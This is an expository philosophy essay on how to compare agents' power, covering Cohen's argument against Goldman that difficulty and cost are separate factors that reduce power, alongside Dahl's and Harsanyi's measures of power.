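# Cost and difficulty as separate dimensions of an agent's power

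## What it means to have a power, and to have more of it

To have the power to do something is to be able to do it. A woman who can swim has the power to cross a river, and so does her neighbour, who cannot swim but owns a boat. Political theorists and philosophers use "power" in this sense to describe what people can do with their bodies, money, tools and place in society, and to compare one person with another. Comparisons are difficult when two people can both do something but one finds it much harder. It may be harder because it takes more effort or skill, or because it requires a sacrifice. In 1978, the philosopher G. A. Cohen took up the question of whether these are separate ways of having less power or one is a version of the other, in a few pages of a book on Marx that replied to a theory of power by Alvin Goldman.

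### Being able to act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "power" broadly enough to include the fragility of a glass, and reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. Speaking French is therefore an ability, but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. For Cohen, a power is always a power to do something, so everything he calls a power is an ability in this sense.

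A person can have an ability without exercising it, as when someone who could raise her arm leaves it in her lap. In one sense, she can also have an ability without any chance to exercise it. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still knows how to hit a serve, and philosophers say that she has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability as well when she is on the service line with a ball and a racquet. Cohen's notion of power is closer to specific ability. In his usage, you have the power to do whatever you are able to do, regardless of whether the ability comes from strength, savings, hired muscle, the protection of the courts or anything else. The tennis player therefore loses a power if her racquet is taken away, even though she keeps her skill.

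He does exclude flukes. In Anthony Kenny's example, which an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* discusses, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. That hit is poor evidence that the player has the power to hit the bull.

"Can" also has a legal and moral use, which Cohen needs to exclude. Legally, a driver "can't" park on a double yellow line, even while he is parked on one. In the sense that matters for power, anyone who is doing something, other than by fluke, is able to do it. The phrase "effective power" refers to what an agent can do in this sense, rather than what the agent has a right or permission to do.

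A person can have a right without the corresponding power, a power without the corresponding right, or both without the power coming from the right. Cohen illustrates the last case by imagining a man with a legal right to travel. A gang of thugs wants to stop him, and the authorities are too weak to restrain them, but he has a stronger gang of his own that can beat the first. He has both the right and the power to travel, yet his right is not an effective one, because his power comes from his gang and not from the right.

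Much writing on politics uses "power" differently, to mean power over people, the influence by which some get others to act as they otherwise would not. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* follows the feminist theorist Amy Allen in distinguishing this power-over from power-to, and treats them as facets of power that presuppose each other. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) describes an ongoing dispute between theorists who reduce all social power to power over others and theorists who start from the power to bring outcomes about. The second starting point is better for comparing agents' powers in general, because power over people is one kind of power to bring outcomes about. An employer who can make a clerk stay late, for example, has the power to bring about the clerk's staying late. But some powers to bring outcomes about, such as the swimmer's power to cross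 the river, are not power over anybody.

Having a power is also different from wanting to use it and from getting what one wants. The political philosopher Brian Barry develops the second distinction in an article that Lukes and Haglund examine in *Power and Luck* (2005). He defines your *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and your *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose one villager wants a bridge, which the council will build with probability 0.7 if she does nothing and 0.75 if she lobbies. Another wants a school, for which the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. She is more likely to get what she wants, but his lobbying makes ten times as much difference. To judge who has more power, Barry considers many possible distributions of other people's preferences. The more opposition an actor can overcome, the more power the actor has.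 By this reasoning, Mexico is not more powerful than Costa Rica merely because its interests coincide more often with those of the United States.

Keith Dowding later built on this, claiming that capitalists whom others had called powerful are often "systematically lucky" instead. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their business, without trying to. This seems right, since getting one's way without trying does not show a lack of power. But the objection does not affect Barry's basic point that people can get what they want without having the power to bring it about.

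### Why Cohen replaced rights with powers

Cohen came to the subject by trying to defend Marx's theory of history by the standards of analytical philosophy. In that theory, a society's economic structure consists of its *relations of production*, roughly who controls the land, the tools and the labour. This structure explains the society's *superstructure*, which includes its legal system. Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, recounts John Plamenatz's objection that the economic structure cannot be described without mentioning rights, which belong to the law. A proletarian, for example, is defined as someone who has the right to sell his labour, which a slave or a serf lacks. If Plamenatz is right, the economic structure is not independent of the law and so cannot explain it.

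Cohen's answer appeared in outline in a paper of 1970 and in full in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), in the chapter that the Spanish edition calls *Base y superestructura, poderes y derechos*. He lays the difficulty out as four claims that a Marxist apparently accepts and that cannot all be true:

- The economic structure consists of relations of production.
- The economic structure is separate from the superstructure and explains it.
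- Law is part of the superstructure.
- Relations of production are, by definition, legal relations: rights over productive forces.

Cohen gives up the claim that relations of production are legal by definition. He thinks Marx described them in the language of property for convenience, because ordinary speech has a much richer vocabulary for ownership than for power. To remove the legal terms, Cohen replaces "right" with "power" in any phrase of the form "the right to do such-and-such". The new phrase names what he calls the matching power. The right to use means of production is replaced by the power to use them. The rights to withhold them, to keep others from using them and to dispose of them are replaced in the same way, as are the corresponding rights over labour power (a person's capacity to work). Wolff reports that Cohen calls the resulting description *rechtsfrei*, or free of law.

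The last of these substitutions, the "power to alienate" a field, still refers to law, because to alienate a field in the legal sense is to arrange that somebody else has the rights over it that I now have. Cohen therefore replaces it with the power to arrange that somebody else has the *powers* over the field that I now have. The two differ because, where the law forbids transfers of ownership, I may be unable to make you the owner but still able to put you in control.

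Cohen tests whether the translation preserves what Marx wanted to say by applying it to the contrast between slave and proletarian. In legal terms, the proletarian owns his labour power and the slave does not. In the translation, the proletarian has the power to withhold his labour and the slave lacks it. An objector will say that this erases the difference, because a slave who refuses to work will probably be killed by his master and a proletarian who refuses to work will starve. Cohen grants the starvation for the sake of argument, but points out that the proletarian can still withhold his labour from any particular capitalist, including his present employer, and live, whereas the slave cannot withhold his from his master and live. The proletarian cannot withhold his labour from all capitalists at once and live, which fits Marx's remark that the worker belongs to the capitalist class and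 not to this or that capitalist.

Describing people's powers leaves open where those powers come from. A squatter may hold a plot with hired toughs, or by spreading the belief that anyone who questions his tenure will burn in hell, while the legal owner of a similar plot relies on the courts. Both have the power to use their land, so both stand in the same relation of production. Powers can also come before legal rights, as when a conquering army forces new working arrangements on a peasantry and legal authority endorses them years later. Cohen admits that in a law-abiding society people have their economic powers because they have the matching rights. But he adds that the society has those rights because they secure those powers, which lets him keep the Marxist order of explanation. The distinction between rights and powers does not depend on whether that last step succeeds.

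Cohen also concedes that not every right is a right to do something. A landowner has a right that nobody else use her land, but "the power that nobody else use it" is ungrammatical. Her right corresponds instead to other people's lack of power to use her land. A full description of an economy in Cohen's manner would therefore record what people are unable to do as well as what they can do.

### Rights are all or nothing, powers are not

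After replacing rights with powers, Cohen finds a difference between them that his procedure had hidden. A person either has a given right or does not, and if two people have the same right, neither has it more than the other. One person can seem to have more of a right than another because rights divide into parts. If one man is allowed to play the trumpet at home at any hour and another only at certain times, the first has more trumpet-playing rights, such as a right to play from nine to ten in the morning and a right to play from ten to eleven, but he does not have any single right to a greater degree than the second.

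Powers vary in degree. Nigel and Fred are both able to go to Brighton, but Nigel owns a car and Fred can barely afford the train fare. Cohen says that Nigel is *more* able to go, though the law does not distinguish between the two men and a list of who can get to Brighton would include both. Even if rights also come in degrees, Cohen replies to a possible objection, powers still vary in a way that rights do not.

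The point matters for Cohen's larger subject. All wage workers have the right to withhold their labour, and outside extreme cases all of them can do so to some extent. That extent varies from worker to worker, and between the typical workers of different stages of capitalism. A purely legal description would miss this variation, and Cohen thinks nobody can properly understand an economic structure without taking it into account.

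### Succeeding if one tries

Before asking about degrees it helps to have some account of what being able is in the first place. The usual starting point is the simple conditional account:

> An agent has the ability to do A if and only if the agent would do A if the agent tried to do A.

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) traces the idea to David Hume and G. E. Moore, who both wanted to show that people could be able to act differently even if prior causes determine everything they do. Hume described liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". Moore used a counterfactual, that the agent would have acted otherwise if she had so chosen.

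The account is attractive because it explains ability without using the notion of ability, and it sorts most ordinary cases correctly. It also separates power from inclination, because a person who never tries might still succeed if he did. Cohen's traveller would complete his journey if he set out, since his gang would beat the other one, so he has the power to travel even if he never wants to leave home. If his gang deserted him, he would fail, so he would lose the power to travel but keep the right.

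Philosophers have found counterexamples to the account. The most troubling involve people who would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try. The account is still a reasonable first approximation, and later accounts are mostly attempts to repair or replace it.

One shortcoming of the simple conditional account is that it treats Nigel and Fred as equally able to get to Brighton. Each would get there if he tried, so the conditional is true of both men, and neither can satisfy it to a greater degree. Jaster requires any adequate theory of ability to allow for degrees, and she counts their absence among the problems of the simple conditional account. She proposes that ability is a matter of succeeding across a large enough proportion of possible situations. This suggests ranking Nigel higher, because he would still arrive if the fares went up or Fred's wallet went missing, and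 so succeeds in more of the situations that might arise. Barry's test suggests ranking the two by how much opposition each could overcome.

Both suggestions have some merit, but neither obviously explains why Fred seems less able than Nigel to go to Brighton. Nobody is opposing Fred's trip, and on an ordinary day, with the trains running and money in his pocket, he will get there as surely as Nigel will. Goldman tried to explain by cost alone how one agent can have more power than another when both would succeed if they tried. Cohen holds that the degree of a person's power to do something depends, among other things, on how hard it is for that person to do it, and that an action can be hard because it is costly, difficult, or both.

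## Harsanyi and Goldman on measuring power by its cost

The idea of measuring power by its cost grew out of a debate about power over people. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl published a formula for the amount of power one person has over another, but it left out what the powerful person has to give up. The economist John Harsanyi proposed adding costs in 1962, and ten years later Goldman made cost part of a general philosophical theory of power.

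### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl starts from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If I stand on a street corner and command all the drivers to keep to the right, they will, but they would have done so anyway, so I have no power over them. A policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most would have gone straight does have power over them.

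Dahl turns this into a number by comparing two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes a certain step, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does not take that step. The amount of A's power, which Dahl calls *M* after the German *Macht*, is the difference:

> *M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

His example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a particular book over the holidays. If his teacher's polite request leaves that chance unchanged, *M* is zero. If the teacher's threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, *M* is 0.98. The measure can also be negative, as when a father's request that his son stay home to mow the lawn reliably makes the boy go swimming instead.

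Dahl separates the amount of power from its *base* (here, the teacher's right to fail Jones), its *means* (the threat) and its *scope* (Jones's holiday reading). He lists five ways in which two people's power might differ, which are base, means, scope, the number of people who respond, and *M*. He thinks only the last three are, strictly, differences in power, and the first two are evidence about them. Cost isn't on the list, and Dahl comes closest to it when he says researchers might want to compare the efficiency of different bases or means, which he treats as a separate inquiry.

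Suppose a second teacher has no authority to fail Jones, and gets him to read the book by phoning him every evening of the holidays. If the chance that he reads it again rises from 0.01 to 0.99, both teachers score 0.98. Yet it is natural to say that the first teacher has more power over what Jones reads, because the first teacher needed only one sentence to get the same result.

The same thing could happen in Dahl's practical work. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. No systematic record existed of what each senator had done before a vote, so they took his own vote as a sign of his earlier position and activity. A senator who had spent a month calling in favours would therefore look the same as one who had merely made his opinion known, if the Senate's decisions matched their votes to the same degree.

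Dahl had reason to keep the formula simple, because he doubted that anyone could combine even scope, numbers and probability into a single scale. In his example, he can get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thinks we cannot say who has more power unless we treat the two relationships as comparable. Adding cost makes such comparisons even harder, but leaving it out does not make the two teachers equal.

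### Harsanyi's two costs

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that an adequate measure of power must include both parties' opportunity costs. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. For the second teacher, it is the value of whatever she would otherwise have done with her evenings.

Harsanyi defines the *cost* of A's power over B as what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its *strength* as what B would lose by refusing. Strength is different from Dahl's *M*, which may be the same for two students who are equally likely to give in to the teacher's threat for different reasons. Failing the course would end the first student's studies. The second would only mildly dislike failing, but he does not much mind reading. If the teacher switched to a much longer and duller book, the first student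 would probably still comply and the second would refuse. Strength therefore bears on how much reluctance A could overcome, which is close to Barry's question of how much opposition an actor could defeat.

The first of these costs is the relevant one when we ask how hard it is for A to act. It includes both the cost of acquiring the power and the cost of using it. The teacher spent years qualifying for a post that lets him fail students, and it now takes him a moment to threaten Jones. The years no longer count when we ask what he can do today, because he cannot get them back by withholding the threat. But they matter a great deal if we want to know what power a school-leaver has over the reading habits of future students. Two people can have the same cost of use and very different costs of acquisition, so a comparison has to specify which cost it concerns.

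Harsanyi also recognised that B can often put pressure on A in return, and he used game theory to develop a separate measure of strength for such cases. In a companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962), he tried to extend his measures of the amount and strength of power to situations with many parties.

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, did not treat cost as essential. He compared five formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, and set Harsanyi's aside in a footnote, saying that his additions "do not affect the basic theory". In one sense this is correct, since *p*₁ − *p*₂ is the same number whatever A spends. Riker was interested in whether power is fundamentally control over outcomes or control over other people, and that question can be discussed without mentioning cost. But Dahl's measure was meant to rank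 people, and a ranking that puts the two teachers level omits something relevant.

Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, was more sympathetic to Harsanyi's account and proposed a modified version of it, though he also found pitfalls in how Harsanyi formulated the costs of power. One of his concerns was influence through anticipated reactions. Subordinates often guess what their superior wants and do it without waiting for an instruction. Dahl had required the powerful person to take some positive action, but this superior does nothing, so getting her way on that occasion costs her nothing. Any theory that makes power depend on cost has to account for such cases.

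### Power as a schedule

How much someone can achieve usually depends on how much cost they are prepared to bear, so a single figure for cost can mislead even when it is accurate. Harsanyi therefore distinguished power at a single point, which is what A can achieve at one level of cost, from power as a schedule, which covers what A can achieve at every level. The schedule is like an economist's production function, which gives a factory's output for each quantity of input.

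Suppose two lobbyists want a legislature to pass the same bill. One has a friend in office, and the other has a large organisation that takes time to mobilise. The table gives invented figures for how much each raises the probability that the bill passes.

| Hours spent | Lobbyist with a friend | Lobbyist with an organisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

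With one hour available, the first lobbyist can do much more than the second, but with a hundred hours, the second can do twice as much as the first. Their curves cross somewhere between ten and a hundred hours, so which lobbyist has more power over the bill depends on how much time they have. One lobbyist would have more power in general if their curve lay above the other's at every point.

A schedule doesn't give us a single number for each person, so anyone who wants a complete ranking has to decide which part of the curve matters.

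### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, wanted a framework for asking whether a "power elite" dominates a country, how power relates to freedom, and what equality of power would involve. He thought that no previous attempt to measure power had provided a comprehensive enough framework.

His theory connects an agent's power with what it *would* get if it wanted it, including things it does not currently want. For example, I have power over whether a window is open if it would be open if I wanted it open and shut if I wanted it shut. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, describes a slave whose preferences always match his master's. The slave may be pleased that the window is open, but if he had wanted it shut and his master had not, it would have stayed open. The theory resembles the conditional account of ability, with wanting in place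 of trying.

Resources explain why such conditionals are true of some people and false of others. I can get the window shut because I have working arms, money to pay someone to shut it, or the authority to tell someone to do it. None of these is a resource for every purpose. Baldwin observes in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that we can identify a power resource only once we know who is trying to get whom to do what. Nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but threatening the voters of New Haven with them would guarantee defeat in an election for mayor. Baldwin compares estimating a country's power in general to asking whether an architect has enough materials before finding out whether he plans a birdhouse or a cathedral.

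So far the theory only separates people who have power over an issue from those who do not. Cost is used to measure how much power they have. Cohen takes from Goldman's paper the thesis that power varies inversely with cost: the more an agent must sacrifice to get an outcome, the less power it has over that outcome. On Cohen's account, Goldman also counts the energy an agent expends as a cost, and this is the part of the theory that Cohen disputes.

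The thesis explains well why Fred seems less able than Nigel to go to Brighton. Nigel gives up a little petrol, while Fred gives up most of his money. We don't need to imagine a rise in train fares to distinguish their abilities.

The philosopher David Braybrooke criticised both the link with cost and what the theory implied about time. In *Power, time, and cost* (1974), Goldman discusses Braybrooke's complaint that, by the theory's standards, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger as Chief Justice some thirty years later. Similarly, a twelve-year-old boy might today have the power to hit the first home run of a baseball season many years away. Braybrooke would say that they have the ability to acquire these powers but do not have them yet. Harsanyi's distinction between acquiring and using power helps here. If we include the cost of acquiring the presidency,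 we could say that the young Nixon had the power to nominate Burger, but at an enormous cost, and so had very little of it. Braybrooke's description seems more natural, and it has the advantage of counting only the costs of using a power.

Goldman returned to measurement in another paper of the same year, *On the measurement of power* (Goldman 1974), which sets out three slightly different schemes for comparing the power of individuals over a given issue. All three use the same basic strategy. Writing two years after he published the theory, Goldman says that even the best of them is not "finally satisfactory", though he thinks the paper identifies the kind of refinement that a fully adequate scheme would need.

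### The inverse rule in numbers

"Varies inversely" has a strict meaning in mathematics. If power is inversely proportional to cost, then

> *P* = *k* / *C*

where *P* is the agent's power to bring about some outcome, *C* is what it costs the agent to do so, and *k* is a constant that fixes the units. Set *k* at 100. An agent who can get the outcome at a cost of 10 then has a power of 10, and an agent who can get it at a cost of 100 has a power of 1. The first has ten times as much power as the second, and would have ten times as much for any other positive value of *k*.

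People also use "inversely" loosely, to mean only that one quantity falls as the other rises. In this sense, the agent whose cost is 10 has more power than the agent whose cost is 100, but we can't say how much more.

The strict version gives strange results even for ordinary costs. If one person can send a message for a penny and another for ten pennies, the first has ten times the power to send it, just as if the costs had been £100 and £1,000. But both can send messages more or less whenever they like, and a difference of nine pence hardly seems to matter. The same saving can also have very different effects. Reducing a cost from 100 to 90 raises power from 1 to about 1.1, while reducing it from 20 to 10 raises power from 5 to 10.

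### When acting costs nothing, or less than nothing

As the cost falls towards zero, the power given by the strict formula grows without limit. At zero the formula gives no answer, because it would divide by zero. If we say that the answer is infinity, then anyone who can open a window at no cost has infinite power to open it, and no one could have more, even someone who could also open it at no cost but far more reliably.

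Zero cost occurs often enough that a theorist can't ignore it. Nagel's superior, whose staff anticipate her wishes, gets her way at no cost. So do many people who do something small when they have nothing better to do.

One could avoid the division by zero by adding a fixed amount to every cost, for example *P* = *k* / (*C* + 1). With *k* still at 100, a free action gets a power of 100, and the agents with costs of 10 and 100 get about 9.1 and 0.99. But the choice of 1 is arbitrary. If we add 50 instead, the agent with a cost of 10 has only two and a half times the power of the other, compared with ten times under the original formula. Even if we agreed to add 1, the ratio would depend on whether we added a pound or a penny. Adding a fixed amount therefore removes the infinity but makes the ratios arbitrary, and those ratios were the strict version's only advantage over the loose one.

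The formula gives worse results when the agent enjoys the act. Suppose a keen gardener would pay £10 to prune her neighbour's hedge. If we subtract what she gains from what she gives up, pruning costs her −10, and the formula gives her a power of −10. She would then have less power to prune the hedge than someone who finds the job a serious sacrifice, at a cost of 100. If she came to enjoy it ten times as much, her power would rise to −1. Dahl's negative power at least made sense, because the father's request had the opposite effect, whereas the gardener does prune the hedge.

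The loose version can still rank the agents, since a negative cost is below zero and zero is below 10. The problem is what the ranking means. Suppose a second gardener has the same tools, strength, skill and free time as the first, but finds pruning mildly boring. The loose version ranks the first gardener as more able to prune the hedge. That seems wrong to me as a description of what they can do. The first gardener is keener, so we should expect her to prune more hedges, but she has no advantage over the second in pruning one.

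A defender could reply that cost should include only sacrifices, so that enjoyment never pushes it below zero. The two gardeners would still be unequal, because the second has to put up with boredom, which is a small sacrifice.

### Whose valuation counts

Two people can value the same sacrifice differently, as the gardeners do, so the rule needs to specify which value to use.

Money alone is an inadequate measure of cost. Nigel and Fred each pay £20 for a ticket, but the loss differs between them in the relevant sense, and a rule that treated it as the same would lose the explanation that made the theory attractive. The obvious alternative is to measure how much each person minds the loss, or how much worse off it makes him by his own standards.

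Suppose two men have the same income, savings and needs, but one is a miser who hates spending £20 on a train ticket and the other barely notices the expense. If cost depends on how much the agent minds paying, the miser has less power to buy the ticket. He would also gain power just by caring less about money, even if his bank balance, the fare and the trains stayed the same.

Braham gives a reason for resisting this in an essay with Manfred Holler, where they argue that a measure of power should not depend on preferences at all. On their view, power belongs to a *game form*, which consists of the players, the options open to them and the outcomes that follow. Adding the players' preferences turns the game form into a game, which lets us predict what the players will do, but power concerns what they are able to do. Braham and Holler were criticizing proposed measures of voting power, but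 their argument applies equally to a measure of cost that depends on what the agent cares about.

I would not extend the argument to every cost that depends on how the agent feels. If climbing the stairs causes one woman severe pain and another none, it is reasonable to count the pain when we compare their power to get upstairs, even though pain is at least partly subjective. The miser's dislike of spending does not seem to reduce his power in the same way. Measuring cost by how much the agent minds treats these cases alike, but a theory of cost needs to distinguish them.

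Measuring a monetary cost as a share of the agent's means is a tolerable compromise. The fare is then a small share for Nigel and a large one for Fred, and the same share for the miser and his neighbour. The compromise is harder to apply to costs other than money. Baldwin points out that political resources have no common standard of value, so a state that can deter a nuclear attack cannot readily exchange that ability for leadership of the Third World, whereas the owner of an oil field can turn it into a factory without much trouble. Similarly, if somebody gives up an hour, a favour and some of her reputation, it is unclear what share of her means she has given up.

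If we measure felt sacrifice instead, we have to compare how much different people mind what they give up. Harsanyi studied that question for years alongside bargaining. Fontaine (2010) describes how Harsanyi moved from relying on empathetic understanding of other people to the more detached perspective of game theory. We may well be able to make the comparison in clear cases, such as a rich man and a poor man each losing £20, but it is unlikely to yield the exact quantities that *P* = *k* / *C* requires.

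Cohen notes that Goldman qualified the inverse rule later in his 1972 paper. A qualified rule could drop the fixed proportion and keep only the claim that a higher cost means less power when other things are equal. This weaker claim avoids the infinite and negative powers and is enough to rank Nigel above Fred. But it does not settle whether boredom or miserliness counts as a cost, because we have to know what counts as a cost before we can judge whether other things are equal. It also still assumes that cost covers everything that makes an action hard.

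## Cohen's argument that difficulty is not a kind of cost

Cohen accepts that cost lowers power, and for his purposes he takes Goldman's inverse rule to be roughly true. But he objects to counting energy as a cost. A person can put great effort into something without giving anything up, and Cohen thinks this person still has less power to do it than someone who could do it with little effort.

Cohen makes the argument in a few paragraphs and does not number its steps, but it has four premises:

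- An action can be costly without being difficult.
- An action can be difficult without being costly.
- If two agents find an action equally difficult, the one for whom it is more costly has less power to do it.
- If an action costs two agents the same, the one who finds it more difficult has less power to do it.

Goldman already accepts that cost lowers power, so Cohen's reply to him needs both premises about difficulty. If every difficult action were as costly as it was difficult, Goldman could measure difficulty by measuring cost. If difficulty affected power only through cost, he could ignore difficult actions that cost nothing.

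Cohen admits that in many contexts people use "hard", "difficult" and "costly" interchangeably, and that no ordinary words have exactly the meanings he wants. He therefore stipulates that an action's difficulty is how much it demands of the agent, and its cost is what the agent sacrifices. So the fact that people say they find it difficult to part with money is not an objection to his argument.

### The taxi and the bicycle

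In a 1978 example, Cohen imagines that he is poor and that a friend desperately needs to get to the airport. He can get the friend there on time by giving him ten pounds for a taxi or by carrying him on the crossbar of a bicycle. Giving him the money is not difficult, since it is in Cohen's pocket and handing it over takes almost no energy, but it is costly because losing ten pounds is a large sacrifice for a poor man. The ride is difficult because it takes a lot of energy, but it costs Cohen nothing. He enjoys cycling, especially over a long distance with a passenger, so he may even gain by it.

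Small changes to the story can make an action more difficult without making it more costly, or the reverse. If Cohen had to fetch the ten pounds from a bank on the other side of London, paying for the taxi would be difficult as well as costly, though he would still give up the same ten pounds. If he hated cycling, the ride would be costly as well as difficult, though the distance and the passenger's weight would be the same.

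Cohen adds that he has less power to get his friend to the airport than he would have if he were rich, and less than he would have with a helicopter on the roof instead of a bicycle in the yard. The comparison with the rich man supports the premise that cost lowers power, because a rich man would hand over the money just as easily but lose less by it. According to Cohen, Goldman applies the same reasoning to threats. If somebody threatens to hurt you for going out tonight, you can still go out, but you are less able to do so than before.

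The helicopter is weaker evidence that difficulty lowers power, because it is also faster than the bicycle and less likely to get the friend there late. Someone who thinks power depends on how reliably an agent succeeds could agree that the helicopter gives Cohen more power, but deny that this has anything to do with effort. To show that difficulty matters, Cohen needs to compare two agents who are equally likely to succeed.

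Cohen used the distinction again in a 1989 article on what egalitarians should try to equalise. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen’s “On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice”*, says the article quickly became canonical. Cohen's examples of costly but easy actions in the article are writing someone a cheque for £500 and revealing a secret that will damage him. His example of a difficult action without a cost is carrying someone to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle, which is not costly because he loves that kind of challenge and has nothing else to do that day.

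The secret is a better example than the cheque or the taxi fare. A poor man who pays out his last ten pounds has used up his means, whether or not he minds, rather as the cyclist has used up his energy. If we count demands on a person's means as a form of difficulty, paying for the taxi is difficult as well as costly. But telling a secret takes only a sentence and leaves the person with as much money and strength as before, even if it ends his marriage. So some costly actions are not difficult, even if paying for the taxi is.

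Cohen also points out that an action approaches the impossible as it becomes more difficult, but approaches the unbearable as it becomes more costly. He can carry one passenger to Heathrow on the bicycle and might just manage two, but he could not move it with ten people on it. Telling a secret might cost someone a friendship, a career or the life of his child, but in each case the telling itself would be easy.

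Impossible actions give a further reason to doubt that difficulty is a kind of cost, because an action can be impossible without involving any great sacrifice. People can't jump over a house, however much they are willing to give up. Goldman could reply that an impossible action has an infinite cost, just as we might assign an infinite price to something nobody will sell. This would fit the inverse rule, since power falls towards zero as cost rises without limit. But calling the cost infinite only records that no sacrifice would be enough, and doesn't explain that this is because the house is too high for human legs to clear.

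### Whether spending energy is a sacrifice

Cohen adapts an example from Goldman in which two senators can each get a favourite bill passed, but one needs to make only three telephone calls while the other has to pull many strings. Cohen thinks that, other things being equal, the first senator has more power to get his bill passed. He thinks this would still be so if both senators enjoyed the work enormously and neither had to forgo any great pleasure to do it. In that case, the second senator has less power because passing the bill is more difficult for him, not because it costs him more.

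In practice, the campaigner would also be more likely to fail, because more of his conversations could go badly. But we can suppose that both senators would certainly succeed if they tried. The one who needs only three calls still seems to have more power over whether his bill passes, though the difference is perhaps less vivid.

Cohen objects to Goldman that spending energy often imposes a cost but is not itself a cost. He agrees that difficult actions are very often costly *because* they are difficult. A long ride can leave the cyclist sore and make him miss dinner. This may be why it seems natural to count energy as a cost. But if the effort causes the soreness, they are two different things, and one can occur without the other.

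In a footnote, Cohen says that the view of difficulty as a kind of cost is deeply rooted in bourgeois thinking, citing Adam Smith's idea of labour as "toil and trouble", which Marx opposed. He also says that *The Joyless Economy*, by the economist Tibor Scitovsky, largely demonstrates what this view has done to economic culture in the United States. But the social origins of an idea do not show that it is false, and people unfamiliar with Smith's idea also find exertion unpleasant.

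Many psychologists would side with Goldman, because they hold that effort feels aversive, and so is inherently costly, and that people avoid it if they can. This is a reasonable generalisation, and it means that a measure of cost will usually capture much of an action's difficulty too. But Cohen's argument only requires that difficult actions without cost be possible, even if they are uncommon. People who climb mountains for recreation when they could take a cable car to the top suggest that such actions are possible.

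A defender of Goldman could say that the climbers do bear a cost, but one outweighed by their enjoyment, just as someone who pays £10 for a meal she values at £30 has still paid £10. The comparison fails because the diner would be glad to have the meal for nothing, whereas the climber would not be glad to reach the summit without climbing, since the exertion is what he came for. Some climbers may enjoy the day as a whole but hate the last hour, and for them that hour is a cost. But the cyclist in Cohen's example enjoys the cycling itself, so he would not pay to be spared any part of the ride.

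### Energy as an opportunity cost

Goldman could give a better reply using Harsanyi's notion of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose the three calls take half an hour and the other senator's campaign takes six weeks. However much the campaigner enjoys those weeks, he cannot spend them on anything else. Time and energy are limited, so it might seem that spending them is always a sacrifice, even when it is pleasant.

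Whether an effort is a sacrifice depends on what else the agent could have done. Cohen's cyclist has nothing else to do, and we can add that a night's sleep will restore his energy. If he stayed at home, he would waste both the afternoon and the energy. The best alternative to the ride is then worth no more to him than the ride, so he loses nothing by setting off, although he still has to pedal all the way to Heathrow with a passenger. If opportunity cost means the value of what the agent gives up, it can be zero even when the action is very difficult.

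Goldman could instead count the alternatives without asking what they are worth to the agent. In a thirty-week session, the campaigner can get five bills passed if he runs one campaign at a time, while his colleague could get five passed in an afternoon. This is a difference in power even if neither of them wants to pass more than one bill. But this measure counts how much of the agents' time and energy the action takes up, whether or not they mind, and that is what Cohen means by difficulty. If Goldman called the result a "cost", he would be accepting Cohen's point and changing the meaning of the word.

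Goldman cannot easily adopt the position, though it is coherent, that the senators in the example differ only in their power to pass bills in general and have equal power to pass any one bill. By the same reasoning, a rich man and a poor man would have equal power to pay for a taxi, and the rich man would merely have more power to buy other things afterwards. But Goldman thinks that the poor man's sacrifice reduces his power to do the particular thing that requires it. He would need a reason to treat effort differently, and he cannot simply say that effort isn't a sacrifice, since that is Cohen's own premise.

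The most promising version of the reply is that an agent's power depends on what acting would cost across a range of circumstances, not only in the actual one. The campaigner gives up nothing this year, but if his daughter fell ill, six weeks of campaigning would become a terrible sacrifice, while his colleague could still make three calls from the hospital. This view gives the right ranking of the senators and explains why difficulty matters to people who happen to enjoy it.

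But this theory differs from the one Cohen attributes to Goldman, on which power depends on what the agent must actually sacrifice. It also relies on difficulty to explain the ranking. The campaign would cost more in those other circumstances because it takes six weeks in all of them. So redescribing energy as an opportunity cost does not show that difficulty is a kind of cost, and Cohen's objection to Goldman succeeds.

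It is less clear whether difficulty would still reduce power if it could never lead to any loss. Testing this would require imagining a senator who always prefers campaigning to anything else, whatever happens to him or his family. It is not obvious what to say about him, and the example of the two senators does not settle the question. One could hold that difficulty is different from cost but matters to power mainly because it exposes people to costs. Cohen's reply to Goldman is compatible with this view, but his remark that difficulty and cost are separate factors in reducing power suggests he would say that difficulty reduces power even without that exposure.

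### The man with painful arms

Cohen's 1989 article applies the distinction to a dispute about equality. Some egalitarians want to equalise welfare, meaning either enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to equalise resources instead, including physical and mental capacities as well as wealth. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains that Dworkin tests the distribution of wealth and goods by asking whether anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own. For disabilities, Dworkin asks how much insurance people would have bought if they had not known their own chances of being disabled.

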